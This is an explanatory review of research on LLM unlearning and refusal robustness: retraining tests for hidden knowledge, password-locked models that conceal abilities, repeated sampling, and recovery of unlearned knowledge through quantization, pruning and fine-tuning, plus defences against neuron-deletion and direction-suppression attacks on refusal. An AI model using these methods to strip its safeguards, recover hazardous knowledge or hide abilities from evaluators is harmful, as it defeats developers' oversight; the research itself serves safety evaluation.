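*Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) studied whether a model can describe a habit it learned from fine-tuning. For example, a model trained to choose risky gambles may call itself risk-seeking, although no training example told it to. The figures are the percentage of answers that showed this self-awareness.

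| Habit learned | Rank-one adapter in one layer | Larger adapters in all layers |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing risky gambles | 100 | 100 |
| Writing insecure code | 85 | 82 |
| Getting the user to say "ring" | 66 | 72 |
| Getting the user to say "spring" | 56 | 68 |

The rank-one adapter fell behind only in the word game, where the behaviour is more complex. The comparison somewhat favours it, because Bozoukov and colleagues report results from whichever single layer worked best. Many of the questions about risk and code also ask for a one-word answer, so a slight push towards a particular word could be enough to pass.

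### Spreading refusal over more neurons

If refusal depends on a small part of a model, training might make it depend on more. In *Addition by Subtraction*, Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026) trained a model further while switching off, a few at a time, the neurons that seemed to matter most for refusal. The model had to learn to refuse using its other neurons. They then switched the original neurons back on, so the finished model had both the old mechanism and whatever the training had added.

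They tested four models against attackers who can inspect and edit a model but do not retrain it. The first two result columns give the average harmfulness of the model's answers, from 0 to 1, after each of two kinds of edit. The third gives the percentage of harmful requests the model fulfilled when attackers reworded them, and the fourth gives the percentage of harmless requests it refused. Each cell shows the result before and after the extra training.

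| Model | Deleting neurons | Suppressing a direction | Reworded requests fulfilled | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.71 → 0.23 | 0.80 → 0.08 | 42 → 13 | 2 → 4 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.81 → 0.11 | 0.75 → 0.05 | 48 → 18 | 5 → 1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.74 → 0.33 | 0.57 → 0.30 | 53 → 33 | 4 → 4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.79 → 0.13 | 0.70 → 0.09 | 69 → 27 | 3 → 1 |

The models resisted attacks better on all three measures, and their MMLU scores changed by between −3.2 and +0.7 points. They still rarely refused harmless requests, though the training data included 150 prompts from the same benchmark as the 100 test prompts.

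Much of the gain came from switching off the right neurons during training. In Gemma, the gradual method lowered the score for neuron deletion from 0.71 to 0.23, while switching off all the important neurons at the start lowered it to 0.38. The same training lowered the score only to 0.50 with random neurons switched off, and to 0.52 with none switched off.

It is less certain that the models became sturdier because refusal had spread. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko did not directly measure how many neurons refusal depended on afterwards. The training might have strengthened refusal in general, which would also explain the better results on reworded requests. A comparison with Circuit Breaker, an earlier defence, counts against this explanation, because resistance to reworded requests evidently doesn't bring resistance to deletion. Circuit Breaker protected Llama-3-8B slightly better against reworded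 requests, but under a second kind of neuron deletion the model still scored 0.79, compared with 0.84 for the undefended model and 0.03 after the gradual method.

They came closest to measuring the wider footprint when they let the attacker delete neurons in 15 rounds instead of five. The harmfulness score rose from 0.23 to 0.27 in Gemma, from 0.11 to 0.25 in Llama-3-8B, from 0.33 to 0.39 in Llama-3.2-3B and from 0.13 to 0.29 in Qwen. All four scores stayed far below the scores the undefended models reached after five rounds. Some of the rise was built into the test, which keeps the most harmful answer to each request from any round. But the test also counts useless answers as harmless, so the scores could have stayed low because so many deletions damaged the model's general abilities.

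## How can hidden knowledge be told apart from removed knowledge?

After unlearning, a model may do no better than guessing on the subject it should have lost. This can happen because the answers are gone from the weights or because the weights still hold them in a form that ordinary questions don't bring out. The most informative test so far is to retrain the model on some of the lost facts and see whether others come back. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, recovered at least 88% of the original accuracy this way for facts learned in pretraining. Some newer unlearning methods do far better on the same test, but passing it doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone.

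### A model that never learned

Ideally, one would compare the unlearned model with a model trained from the start on everything except the forget set. Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, write the goal of unlearning as

U(M, D_f) ≈ A(D_r),

where M is the original model, U is the unlearning procedure, D_f is the forget set, and A is the training procedure applied to the retain set D_r alone. Training a large model twice costs too much for most researchers, so this comparison usually exists only for small models or for facts that researchers added by fine-tuning. (Leaving data out of pretraining is also a possible safeguard in its own right.)

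The comparison matters because a model that never learned a fact may still get it right. *When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026) studies knowledge-graph embeddings, which store facts as links between entities. Even a model retrained without the deleted facts recovered some of them from the rest of the graph when given new data. The researchers therefore count only the recovery beyond the retrained model's as leakage.

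Deeb and Roger define removal for a single fact. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. Suppose it had been founded in 1949 instead, and a model had learned that. If unlearning removes the fact, the finished weights should not differ in any predictable way between the two cases. In symbols,

I(U(θ), Y) = 0,

where Y is the answer, θ is the weights before unlearning, and I is mutual information, the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. The definition only suits facts that nobody could work out from general knowledge. Nobody can calculate this quantity for a real model, so Deeb and Roger designed a test that estimates whether it is high.

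### Retraining on some facts and testing on others

The test has four steps:

1. Collect facts that the model knows and that give no help in guessing one another.
2. Unlearn all of them.
3. Split them at random into two groups, T and V, and retrain the model on T.
4. Test the model on V.

Retraining on T should also restore the answers in V if unlearning taught the model a general habit of not answering such questions. It can't restore them if unlearning deleted them, because they can't be learned from T.

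This only works if the facts are independent. Otherwise retraining can teach the model the answers again, as it may have done in Lo and colleagues' experiment with place names. Deeb and Roger removed near-duplicates from WMDP, along with questions that test the same skill through a common template, leaving 785 of the 3,260 questions on biosecurity and cybersecurity. In an early version of another dataset, which pairs invented names with random birth years, a few names accidentally appeared twice with different years. Retraining recovered the unlearned facts in that version. After Deeb and Roger removed the duplicates, retraining mostly failed to recover the facts for two of the three unlearning methods.

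They measure the result as

recovery rate = (accuracy on V of the unlearned model after retraining) / (accuracy on V of the original model after retraining).

Both models get the same retraining, so practice with the question format can't explain a high recovery rate. But even if the knowledge has been completely removed, the rate won't be zero, because guessing scores 25%. If the original model scores 65%, guessing gives a recovery rate of 38%. A rate of 88% means a score of 57%, which is about four fifths of the way from guessing to the original score.

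### What came back

Deeb and Roger mainly tested Llama 3 8B, on four sets of facts:

- Years has major events of the 20th century and their dates.
- MMLU supplies questions from different groups of subjects, so that T and V never share a subject.
- WMDP-Deduped is the filtered version of WMDP.
- Random Birthdays has the invented names and birth years, which the model first had to learn by fine-tuning.

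Each run used 628 facts for retraining and 157 for testing. Unlearning used plain sentences, while retraining and testing used multiple-choice questions, because a method should remove a fact however the model is asked about it.

Deeb and Roger tried three unlearning methods. Gradient difference raises the model's loss on the forget set while lowering it on the retain set. RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) disturbs the model's internal vectors on harmful text and preserves them on other text. The third method trains the model on wrong answers. They set the strength of each method so that accuracy on the retain set fell by no more than 5%.

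For the three sets of facts from pretraining, the recovery rate was above 88% with every method. More aggressive unlearning didn't prevent recovery. Retraining still brought back most of the dates in Years even when RMU was strong enough to reduce accuracy on the retain set to 25%.

On the invented birthdays, RMU again had a high recovery rate, but the other two methods had rates below 35%. A model that had never seen the birthdays reached at most 31.2% accuracy after the same retraining, so a rate below 35% suggests that little hidden knowledge remained. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes superficial changes that are easy to reverse. If so, experiments that add facts by fine-tuning and then unlearn them overstate how well unlearning works on knowledge from pretraining. However, Deeb and Roger tested only one dataset of facts added by fine-tuning.

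### How later methods score

Newer methods leave much less to recover. In *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, Sondej and Yang (2025) filter patterns shared by many texts out of each unlearning step, so that the step mostly affects what is specific to the unwanted fact. In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) combine CIR with their own method, MCU, which steers unlearning away from the directions in which the model's internal vectors vary most. Both build on MLP Breaking, which pushes the outputs of MLP layers away from their original values. The table gives Llama-3.1-8B's percentage accuracy on the held-out facts before and after retraining on the other facts.

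| Method | WMDP-Bio | WMDP-Cyber | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 64.0 | 57.6 | 68.4 |
| RMU | 26.7 → 49.8 | 28.7 → 54.6 | 33.0 → 64.3 |
| MLP Breaking | 29.9 → 58.8 | 27.3 → 55.8 | 27.0 → 51.5 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 22.1 → 29.7 | 20.2 → 37.2 | 32.7 → 39.4 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 22.8 → 26.4 | 25.9 → 31.6 | 25.9 → 30.9 |

With all three combined, scores after retraining are within seven points of random guessing, and MMLU scores fall by at most a little over one point. RMU alone lowers MMLU scores by 8 to 20 points and still fails the test.

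These figures can't be converted to recovery rates because the table doesn't include the original model's score after the same retraining. *Beyond Superficial Forgetting* (2025) uses "recovery" to mean accuracy after retraining minus accuracy before it, so its figures can't be compared with Deeb and Roger's either.

The tests can also be small. Sondej and Yang use 112 biology questions, and only a fifth of those are held-out facts, so a single question can move the score by more than four points. Another concern is that researchers developed these methods to resist this very kind of retraining. Deeb and Roger define success by the strongest attack anyone can find, but Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether their method resists jailbreaks or storing the weights at lower precision.

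### Trying the test on hidden abilities

One way to check a test for hidden knowledge is to run it on a model that certainly has some. Deeb and Roger built such a model by training only the first half of its layers on the invented birthdays, until it answered 98% correctly. They then unlearned some of the birthdays by changing only the second half. The first half still held the facts, but accuracy on the unlearned birthdays fell to 35%, compared with 82% on the others. In the held-out test, accuracy on the unlearned birthdays rose to 83%.

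In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) hid whole abilities by training models to perform well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. They then tried to recover the abilities by fine-tuning without the password. In programming and mathematics, fine-tuning on one good worked answer was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. MMLU needed a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer carries less information than a full solution.

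In the closest parallel to the held-out test, password-locked models were fine-tuned on one area and tested on the rest. Examples from one branch of mathematics unlocked all the others, and examples from one group of MMLU subjects usually unlocked much of the remainder. In a model with both mathematics and programming locked, examples of one also helped unlock the other, even when the two had different passwords. This supports the held-out test's central assumption that unlocking hidden knowledge in one area tends to unlock it in others. Examples from an area that had never been locked worked poorly, so the retraining data should come from what the developer tried to remove.

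The same experiments show how a test can miss a hidden ability. Fine-tuning on a weaker model's answers restored only part of the performance. RL often worked, but it failed when the locked model's visible answers were so poor that there was almost nothing to reward. In a toy task, small models locked from the start of training took two to four times as many examples to unlock as models locked later by fine-tuning. Greenblatt and colleagues add that a password is a simple switch and that their models had been trained heavily on the hidden ability, so abilities hidden in other ways may be harder to bring out.

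### Signs inside the model

Retraining is expensive, so it would help if measurements of the unlearned model could predict the outcome. Xu and colleagues ran the original and the changed model on the same texts and compared their internal vectors, layer by layer. They used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most, and two other tools:

- PCA similarity is the cosine of the angle between the main direction of variation in the original model and that in the changed model. A value of 1 means that the direction hasn't moved.
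- PCA shift is how far a layer's average vector has moved in the plane of the original model's two main directions. Averaging the distance over all layers gives the mean PCA distance.
- Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares which texts each model represents as similar to one another. It runs from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (nearly identical).
- Fisher information is the average squared gradient for each weight, which indicates how sensitive the model's predictions are to that weight.

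Researchers applied 100 unlearning requests in a row to Yi-6B, an open model with 6 billion weights, using gradient ascent, which raises the loss on the data to be forgotten (the forget set). They then retrained the model on the forget set. Its original accuracy on this set was 78.9%.

| Learning rate for unlearning | Accuracy after unlearning | Mean PCA distance | Accuracy after retraining | Mean PCA distance |
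|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000003 | 16.8 | 9.6 | 80.8 | 2.1 |
| 0.000005 | 9.1 | 11.5 | 80.0 | 1.4 |
| 0.00003 | 0.0 | 133.2 | 2.1 | 104.6 |

All three models looked ruined after unlearning, but the distances already distinguished the two that would recover from the one that would not. CKA and PCA similarity also returned to high values in the two recoverable models but stayed low in the third.

The retraining data contained the forgotten material, so the recovery on the forget set could be new learning. The recovery on the retain set is better evidence of hidden knowledge, because the retraining data came only from the forget set. At the middle learning rate, accuracy on the retain set fell from 65.5% to 6.2% after unlearning and returned to 65.0% after retraining. Most of the retain-set knowledge that seemed lost must have been hidden rather than removed.

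Xu and colleagues classify forgetting by whether it can be reversed and whether it is catastrophic, meaning that it also destroys knowledge the model should keep. The model with the large distance had lost almost everything, so its distance indicates general damage rather than the removal of chosen facts. A large distance can also occur without any loss, because rotating the residual stream and its matrices together would change the main directions but none of the model's answers. Such a rotation would not change CKA, which is a reason to use more than one measure.

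Ideally, forgetting would be both targeted and permanent. Xu and colleagues found no such forgetting in their main experiments, where retraining on a tenth of the forget set was enough to restore performance. They came closer with a method that updates only the most influential weights. It lowered accuracy on the forget set from 78.9% to 37.8%, and retraining on part of the retain set raised it only to 46.9%. They call this forgetting "seemingly irreversible", and the caution is warranted because this retraining used none of the forget set. The model also lost 9.6 points on the knowledge it was supposed to keep.

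### Asking the same question many times

Benchmarks usually record the single answer that a model considers most likely. A model that ranks the right answer second would fail, but might give that answer if someone sampled it repeatedly. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, measure this by taking the best of k sampled answers:

leak@k = E[max(S₁, ..., S_k)],

where S is an answer's score, from 0 to 1. If every answer has a 1% chance of being right, the chance of at least one right answer in 128 samples is 1 − 0.99¹²⁸, or 72%.

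The researchers tested a small Llama model on TOFU, a benchmark about 200 invented authors, 20 of whom the model must forget. TOFU is small enough to allow the ideal comparison, which is with a model trained without those 20 authors. The figures are the average percentage of questions for which the model gave at least one right answer. Negative preference optimization (NPO) trains the model to disfavour the forget-set answers, and BLUR-NPO is a later variant. RULE, their own method, repeatedly samples the model and adds any leaked answers to the forget set.

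| Model | 1 sample | 128 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 28.8 | 88.6 |
| Trained without the 20 authors | 16.9 | 62.2 |
| NPO | 20.6 | 74.5 |
| BLUR-NPO | 10.9 | 55.2 |
| RULE | 0.1 | 4.1 |

The model in the second row was never trained on these authors, yet it reaches 62.2% by plausible guessing. Only the 12.3 points by which NPO's 74.5% exceeds that baseline suggest hidden knowledge, compared with an excess of 26.4 points for the original model. Without such a baseline, repeated sampling would greatly overstate how much an unlearned model still holds.

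RULE's score of 4.1%, by contrast, is suspiciously low, because a model that lacked the knowledge would guess right far more often. Either the RULE model refuses to answer, or it avoids the right answers, which means its weights must still hold information about them. Suppressing the answers may be acceptable to a developer who only wants to keep them from users, but it isn't removal as Deeb and Roger define it.

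A 2026 experiment tested whether training could exploit this kind of leakage. It used a copy of Llama-2-7B in which unlearning had changed one matrix so that the model answered "I don't know" to questions about a set of fictitious contracts. The model still gave the right answer about 5% of the time on a single attempt and about 30% of the time within 16 attempts. RL that rewarded matches with the right answers then raised the single-attempt figure to 60%. The model may have learned some of these answers during RL, because the rewards depended on the right answers and the experiment had no comparison model trained without the contracts.

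### Is unlearning a form of refusal?

Unlearning may only teach a model to refuse questions on one subject. If so, it could involve as small a part of the model as refusal does, and suppressing the refusal direction should bring the knowledge back. Another 2026 experiment tested this on six copies of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, each modified with a different unlearning method targeting the biology part of WMDP.

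Only one copy had a direction that clearly controlled refusal. Suppressing it cut refusals of harmful requests from 98% to zero, but accuracy on the biology questions did not rise, and the confidence interval excluded a gain of more than 1.4 points. Suppressing matched and random directions had no effect on accuracy either. Unlearning and refusal seem to work separately in this copy. The tests on the other five were inconclusive. In the copy unlearned with RMU, suppressing the candidate direction only partly reduced refusals. Another copy complied with most harmful requests before any suppression, and the remaining three wrote too incoherently for a valid test.

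The same experimenter then fine-tuned all six copies on GSM8K, which contains mathematics and no biology. The copy unlearned with RMU rose from 28.1% to 69.5% on the biology questions, close to the original model's 73.2%, while its MMLU score fell slightly. Its biological knowledge must still have been in the weights, though refusal may have played no part in hiding it.

### Did retraining teach the answers or repair the model?

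Results like this answer the most obvious objection to retraining tests, that retraining may teach the model the knowledge it seems to reveal. A model can't learn virology from grade-school mathematics. When the training data is closer to the subject, the independence of the facts addresses the same objection, though less completely. Excess description length might show how much a model learned during retraining, but it would not by itself show whether the old answers had survived.

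Retraining can also repair general damage. In the GSM8K experiment, a copy unlearned with a form of gradient difference rose from 26.4% to 54.1% in biology, but its MMLU score also rose, from 24.9% to 54.7%. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) reports that fine-tuning partly repaired a collapsed model without specifically restoring the targeted knowledge. A rise on the forget set is therefore much stronger evidence of hidden knowledge when scores on unrelated subjects stay level.

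A subtler objection to Deeb and Roger's test appears in the comments on *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights*, a post about the test. If someone removed everything about Harry Potter from a model with perfect precision, the gap left behind might itself reveal what was missing, so that a little training on the subject would restore the rest. The test would then indicate hidden knowledge even though the facts were gone. The reply in the comments is that such a gap offers little safety, because someone misusing the model might also reconstruct the content from it. The objection also fails under the mutual-information definition, because a gap that reveals the facts still contains information about them.

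### What multiple-choice scores miss

Multiple-choice scores can miss knowledge that a model still has. *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning* (2026) tests models that take both images and text, after training them on questions with the options in several orders. Of the questions the unlearned models failed on one science benchmark, they answered 25% correctly in every other option order tested. For a model retrained without the unlearned data, the figure was 6%. On a second benchmark, the figures were nearly the same (9% and 7%).

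A score at the level of guessing can also come from a broken model. Reisizadeh and colleagues found that the WMDP accuracy of a model unlearned with NPO stayed at 26% however many times they sampled it. When they added a fifth option for not knowing the answer, the model chose it more than 90% of the time, and its free-form answers were gibberish.

Recovered scores can also mislead. In the experiment with six copies of Llama, the experimenter also recovered biology answers by suppressing a direction linked to the forgotten material, then read two of the copies' explanations. Only 40% to 47% of the newly correct choices came with reasoning that supported them, compared with 60% to 63% of those that had been correct throughout. Recognising an answer is also easier than producing it. Sondej and Yang found that one type of unlearning strongly prevented a model from recalling harmful answers but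 not from picking them out of a list. Written answers are the more relevant test for a developer worried about misuse.

### When nothing comes back

Knowledge can remain in a model even when an attempt to recover it fails. Deeb and Roger give the example of a method that hides each fact in a different part of the model. Retraining on T would uncover the facts in T but not those in V, even though the model still contained them. The comments on Roger's post describe a worse case, in which a developer hides the information behind a password and makes the model strongly resistant to fine-tuning. The model would pass the held-out test, but anyone with the password could get the hazardous information.

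The test is also better suited to facts than to skills. Deeb and Roger note that it is hard to divide a skill such as programming into independent parts, so the test can't easily show whether the deletions that took Llama's HumanEval score to zero removed its ability to program or only blocked it. The experiments with password-locked models suggest a partial substitute, which is to remove two unrelated skills in the same way, retrain the model on one, and test it on the other.

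## Why does unlearning come undone, and do larger changes last longer?

Unlearning comes undone because most methods suppress knowledge but leave the weights that produce it largely intact, so it can take very little to reverse the suppression. In one experiment, storing an unlearned model's weights less precisely, without any training, brought back most of a text that the model had stopped reciting. Larger changes tend to last longer, but durability doesn't depend on size alone, and the largest changes often ruin the model.

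### A wrapper around working machinery

In 2023, Jain and colleagues fine-tuned small models, mostly on artificial tasks, and concluded that fine-tuning rarely alters a model's existing abilities and instead adds a thin "wrapper" that changes how the model uses them. A little further training can remove the wrapper. If unlearning works the same way, a small opposite change should restore the knowledge.

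Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Erase or Hide?*, looked for such a wrapper in individual neurons. They made 3-billion-weight Llama and Qwen models forget facts about celebrities and estimated each neuron's influence on the forgotten answer as

influence = h × ∂P/∂h,

where h is the neuron's activity and P is the probability of the answer. Neurons with positive influence support the answer, and neurons with negative influence work against it. Erasing a fact should weaken the support. With most of the methods tested, the opposition grew by more than the support shrank, so unlearning had mainly recruited neurons to suppress the answer.

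These scores are only estimates for small changes in activity, so a retraining experiment by Yang and colleagues is better evidence. They added a penalty to gradient difference, a standard unlearning method, to stop negative influence from changing. They then retrained the models on a tenth of the forget set and tested them on the other forgotten facts. Llama got 48.1% of these right without the penalty and 14.8% with it, while Qwen got 27.8% and 4.8%. The models with the penalty also kept more of the knowledge they were supposed to keep. But blocking suppression isn't the only way to limit recovery, since Llama unlearned with NPO and no penalty recovered only 18.3%.

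Another test is to remove part of the change that unlearning made and see what returns. In *Beyond forgetting*, Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) made Zephyr-7B, an open chat model, unlearn hazardous biology and cybersecurity by pushing its internal vectors along a fixed random direction whenever it processed such text. Its accuracy on WMDP's biology questions fell from 63.9% to 26.8%. Deleting a single direction, the average difference between the unlearned model's internal vectors and the original's, raised accuracy to 62.8%. Zeroing the weights that mattered for the unlearning but not for ordinary text raised it to 57.2%. MMLU scores rose by less than two points either time, so a general repair of the model can't explain the recovery.

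Zeroing weights is unlikely to teach a model biology, so the knowledge must have survived the unlearning. It is less surprising that one direction was enough to undo the unlearning, because this method works by adding one vector. Other methods may suppress knowledge in a way that is harder to undo in one step.

### Forgotten images that return

It is hard to identify exactly which training examples taught a language model a fact, and retraining the model without them takes too much compute. Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) avoided both problems in *From Dormant to Deleted* by using image classifiers. Their main model, ResNet-18, has about 11 million weights and learned to sort 50,000 small images into ten classes. The forget set was 500 of the 5,000 images of aeroplanes.

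The experiment used atypical aeroplanes, which a model usually misclassifies unless it has trained on them. Typical ones would leave nothing to measure, because a model classifies nearly all of them correctly even without having seen them.

After unlearning, accuracy on the forgotten aeroplanes was around 50%, close to that of a model trained from scratch without them. Siddiqui and colleagues then fine-tuned both models on the retained images alone. The unlearned model's accuracy on the forgotten aeroplanes rose to nearly 100% with several of the unlearning methods, while the other model's stayed at about 50%. Since the retained images didn't improve the model trained from scratch, the recovered information must still have been in the unlearned model's weights.

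The result was even clearer when the 500 atypical images came from all ten classes. The model trained without them stayed at very low accuracy, while many of the unlearned models again reached nearly 100%.

### What distance in weight space predicts

Siddiqui and colleagues compared the unlearned weights θ′ with the original weights θ in two ways. One was the ordinary distance between them,

‖θ′ − θ‖ = √(Σᵢ (θ′ᵢ − θᵢ)²).

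The other was to build a series of models on the straight line between the two,

θ(α) = (1 − α)θ + αθ′,

and measure their accuracy as α goes from 0 to 1. If accuracy collapses partway, a barrier separates the two models. If it doesn't, they are "linearly connected", and fine-tuning can presumably slide from one to the other.

The methods that failed worst had barely changed the weights. They included one that assigns random labels to the forgotten images and two that act on the model's outputs or internal vectors. One of these methods, SCRUB, produced a model with no barrier between it and the original. Methods that shrink the weights while training on the retained images changed the weights more, and their unlearning was harder to undo. A barrier also separated the model trained from scratch from the original, although both started from the same random weights.

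The researchers then tried to create distance on purpose. Their regulariser trains the model to minimise

(loss on retained images) − λ × ‖θ′ − θ‖,

so the model earns a lower total by moving away from its original weights, as long as it still classifies the retained images well. An even simpler method adds random noise to every weight and then repairs the model on the retained images. Both resisted relearning much better than the existing methods. A third method, which tries to create a barrier directly, did create one but moved the weights less, and it resisted less well on the ten-class images. Distance was therefore the better predictor of the two.

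The methods that resisted best also had the lowest accuracy on new images. It is unclear how well the regulariser works on a network with twice as many weights, because the paper says both that it became susceptible there and that it was highly robust.

The two successful methods disturb the whole network rather than targeting the forgotten images, and they rely on the retained data to rebuild what the model should keep. This makes them similar to training from scratch. They also save little time, since unlearning took about 2.5 hours per model and the original training took about 3. For a language model, the equivalent of the retained images would be most of the pretraining text.

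Moving the weights a long way can't be enough to make unlearning last, because swapping two neurons along with their connections, or rotating a residual stream, moves the weights without changing any output. The image experiments support the narrower claim that a model whose weights have moved only a short distance has probably kept what it was meant to lose.

### Which data bring the knowledge back?

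The retained images included 4,500 other aeroplanes, so the retraining data was closely related to what the model had forgotten. Experiments on language models have produced conflicting results about how closely related the data must be to undo unlearning.

One view is that the topic of the retraining text affects how much a model relearns. Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) made a model forget a passage from a Harry Potter novel, then fine-tuned it on general descriptions of the characters, after which it reproduced the passage. In BLUR, a later benchmark from the same group, the retraining texts closest in topic to the forgotten material restored the most of it.

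Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, found that comparison flawed because the closest texts also made up the largest sets, so the model received more updates from them. When they gave each set the same number of updates and counted its best score at any point, most of the advantage disappeared. On the Harry Potter benchmark, meaningless "Lorem ipsum" filler did about as well as text about the characters. But this result also has a weakness, because the benchmark scores how many words an answer shares with the original model's answer. A damaged model could therefore score higher by recovering ordinary phrasing, without recovering any of the unlearned knowledge.

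The main experiment counted only exact answers. The researchers took a Llama 2 model trained on TOFU's invented authors, made it forget ten of them, and tested whether retraining would restore those authors' full names. One retraining set asked other questions about the same ten authors, such as where they were born. The other asked for full names, in the same form as the test, but of different authors. After long unlearning with gradient ascent, the first set restored nothing even though it contained the forgotten names, while the second, which didn't contain them, restored forgotten names within a few updates.

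Yoon and colleagues explain that unlearning comes undone because it mostly suppresses the wording of answers. All the answers began with something like "The full name of the author is", and unlearning suppressed this phrase more than the names that followed. Retraining on the same phrase with other names lifted the suppression. When they varied the form of the questions before unlearning, the suppression fell more evenly on the names, and after enough unlearning the same retraining restored none of them. The model also kept more of its other knowledge. They also found that LoRA restored forgotten answers faster than retraining all the weights did, which fits the idea that unlearning puts only a thin wrapper around the knowledge.

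Dang and colleagues report a case in which training on hazardous texts or related scientific texts fully restored the forgotten knowledge, even across the two subjects, but training on unrelated Wikipedia articles did not.

| Experiment | Retraining data | Did the forgotten material return? |
|---|---|---|
| Siddiqui and colleagues, image classifier | Retained images, some of the same class | Yes, almost completely |
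| Yoon and colleagues, Llama 2 | Other facts about the same authors | No, after long unlearning |
| Yoon and colleagues, Llama 2 | The same question about other authors | Yes, within a few updates |
| Yang and colleagues, Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5 | General instructions and answers | Doubtful in 12 of 14 cases |
| Dang and colleagues, Zephyr | Related scientific text | Yes, fully |
| Dang and colleagues, Zephyr | Wikipedia articles | No |

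The fourth row is doubtful because Yang and colleagues stopped unlearning when accuracy reached 33%, apparently the level of guessing, and the recovered accuracy was no higher than that in 12 of the 14 cases. The clearest exception was Qwen unlearned with gradient ascent, whose accuracy recovered to 63.6%.

Much of the disagreement probably comes from what each method had done to the model. In the Zephyr experiment, Wikipedia articles were also the retain set, so unlearning had already trained the model to keep its internal vectors unchanged on such text. Further training on Wikipedia therefore had little to correct. The suppression switched on only for text about biology or cybersecurity, so retraining had to use text that triggered it in order to undo it.

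This can't be the whole explanation, because in the experiment with six copies of Llama, retraining on grade-school mathematics restored most of the biology knowledge that RMU had suppressed, and RMU is closely related to the method used on Zephyr. The difference may come from the form of the data, since the mathematics set and the biology test both consist of questions with answers, while Wikipedia consists of articles. This is a guess, because the models differed too, but one could test it by turning the Wikipedia articles into questions with answers and repeating the retraining.

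### Recovery through compression

Some unlearning doesn't survive the ordinary steps that developers take to make a model smaller. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, made models forget news articles or the Harry Potter books and then rounded the weights. Rounding to N bits replaces each weight w with

Q(w) = Δ × round(w/Δ), where Δ = (largest weight in the block) / 2^(N−1).

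The allowed values are 16 times as far apart with 4 bits as with 8 bits. The table shows how closely the models' continuations matched the real text of the books, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Model | Not rounded | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 |
| Trained without the books | 14.3 | not reported | 13.6 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gradient ascent, held close to the original on retained text | 13.0 | 12.4 | 75.6 |
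| NPO, held close to the original on retained text | 12.4 | 11.7 | 70.9 |

With unlearning methods that protect the model's other knowledge, the model kept an average of 21% of the knowledge it was meant to forget. Rounding its weights to 4 bits raised that average to 83%. The model trained without the books did not get better at reciting them after rounding, so rounding doesn't by itself cause that improvement.

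Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the small size of the change. Unlearning methods that protect other knowledge change the weights only slightly, so most weights round to the same value as before, and the rounded model is nearly the same as the rounded original. A change smaller than Δ, the gap between adjacent rounded values, can still have an effect, although Zhang and colleagues say it can't. If Δ is 0.02 and unlearning moves a weight by 0.0001, the weight has about a 0.5% chance of crossing a rounding boundary, and if it does, its rounded value jumps by the full 0.02. The average change is therefore preserved, as it is in DARE, but it comes from a few large jumps, so the result is very noisy. With 8 bits, the chance is 8% and the noise is much smaller.

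Xu and colleagues found that quantization failed to restore forgotten knowledge, which seems to contradict this, but they report that failure for models whose general performance had already collapsed. The model trained with plain gradient ascent in the table had also lost everything it was supposed to keep. In both cases, the changes to the weights were too large for rounding to erase. Yet retraining restored many of Xu and colleagues' collapsed models, so knowledge that neither rounding nor a jailbreak prompt recovers may still be in the weights.

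A 2026 experiment extended the test to pruning, using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and TOFU. Before unlearning, the model's average probability for the right answers about the authors to be forgotten was 0.99, compared with 0.10 for a model trained without those authors.

| Unlearning method | Uncompressed | Rounded to 4 bits | Smallest 20% of weights zeroed | Smallest 30% zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
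| Gradient difference | 0.03 | 0.67 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| SimNPO, a variant of NPO | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.33 | 0.94 |
| RMU | 0.07 | 0.65 | 0.96 | 0.94 |

Pruning restored nearly everything the models had unlearned and left them about as useful as before, or more useful. The questions were about invented authors, so the answers must have come from the weights that remained.

Pruning can undo unlearning by setting weights to zero if those weights were close to zero before unlearning and stayed close to zero afterwards. Zeroing them removes the whole change and little else from the model. In the experiment, the largest changes were concentrated among the smallest weights. With gradient difference, 76% of the most-changed weights in one type of MLP matrix were in the smallest tenth.

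### Testing size and spread

In the same experiment, SimNPO changed the weights about twice as much as gradient difference and three to four times as much as RMU, and it held up best under rounding and moderate pruning. The size of the change otherwise predicted little. RMU changed the weights less than gradient difference did, but rounding undid both about equally, and at the heaviest pruning all three methods failed to a similar degree.

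Zhang and colleagues deliberately used larger steps, which also protected unlearning against rounding. They raised the learning rate but updated only the parts of the model most relevant to the forget set. With one version of NPO, rounding to 4 bits had raised the score for reciting the books from 3.2 to 66.0, but with the larger steps the score stayed at 0.0 after rounding. The side effects varied, and one model's score on a test of truthfulness fell from 35.1 to 0.2. The researchers describe the method as very sensitive to its settings.

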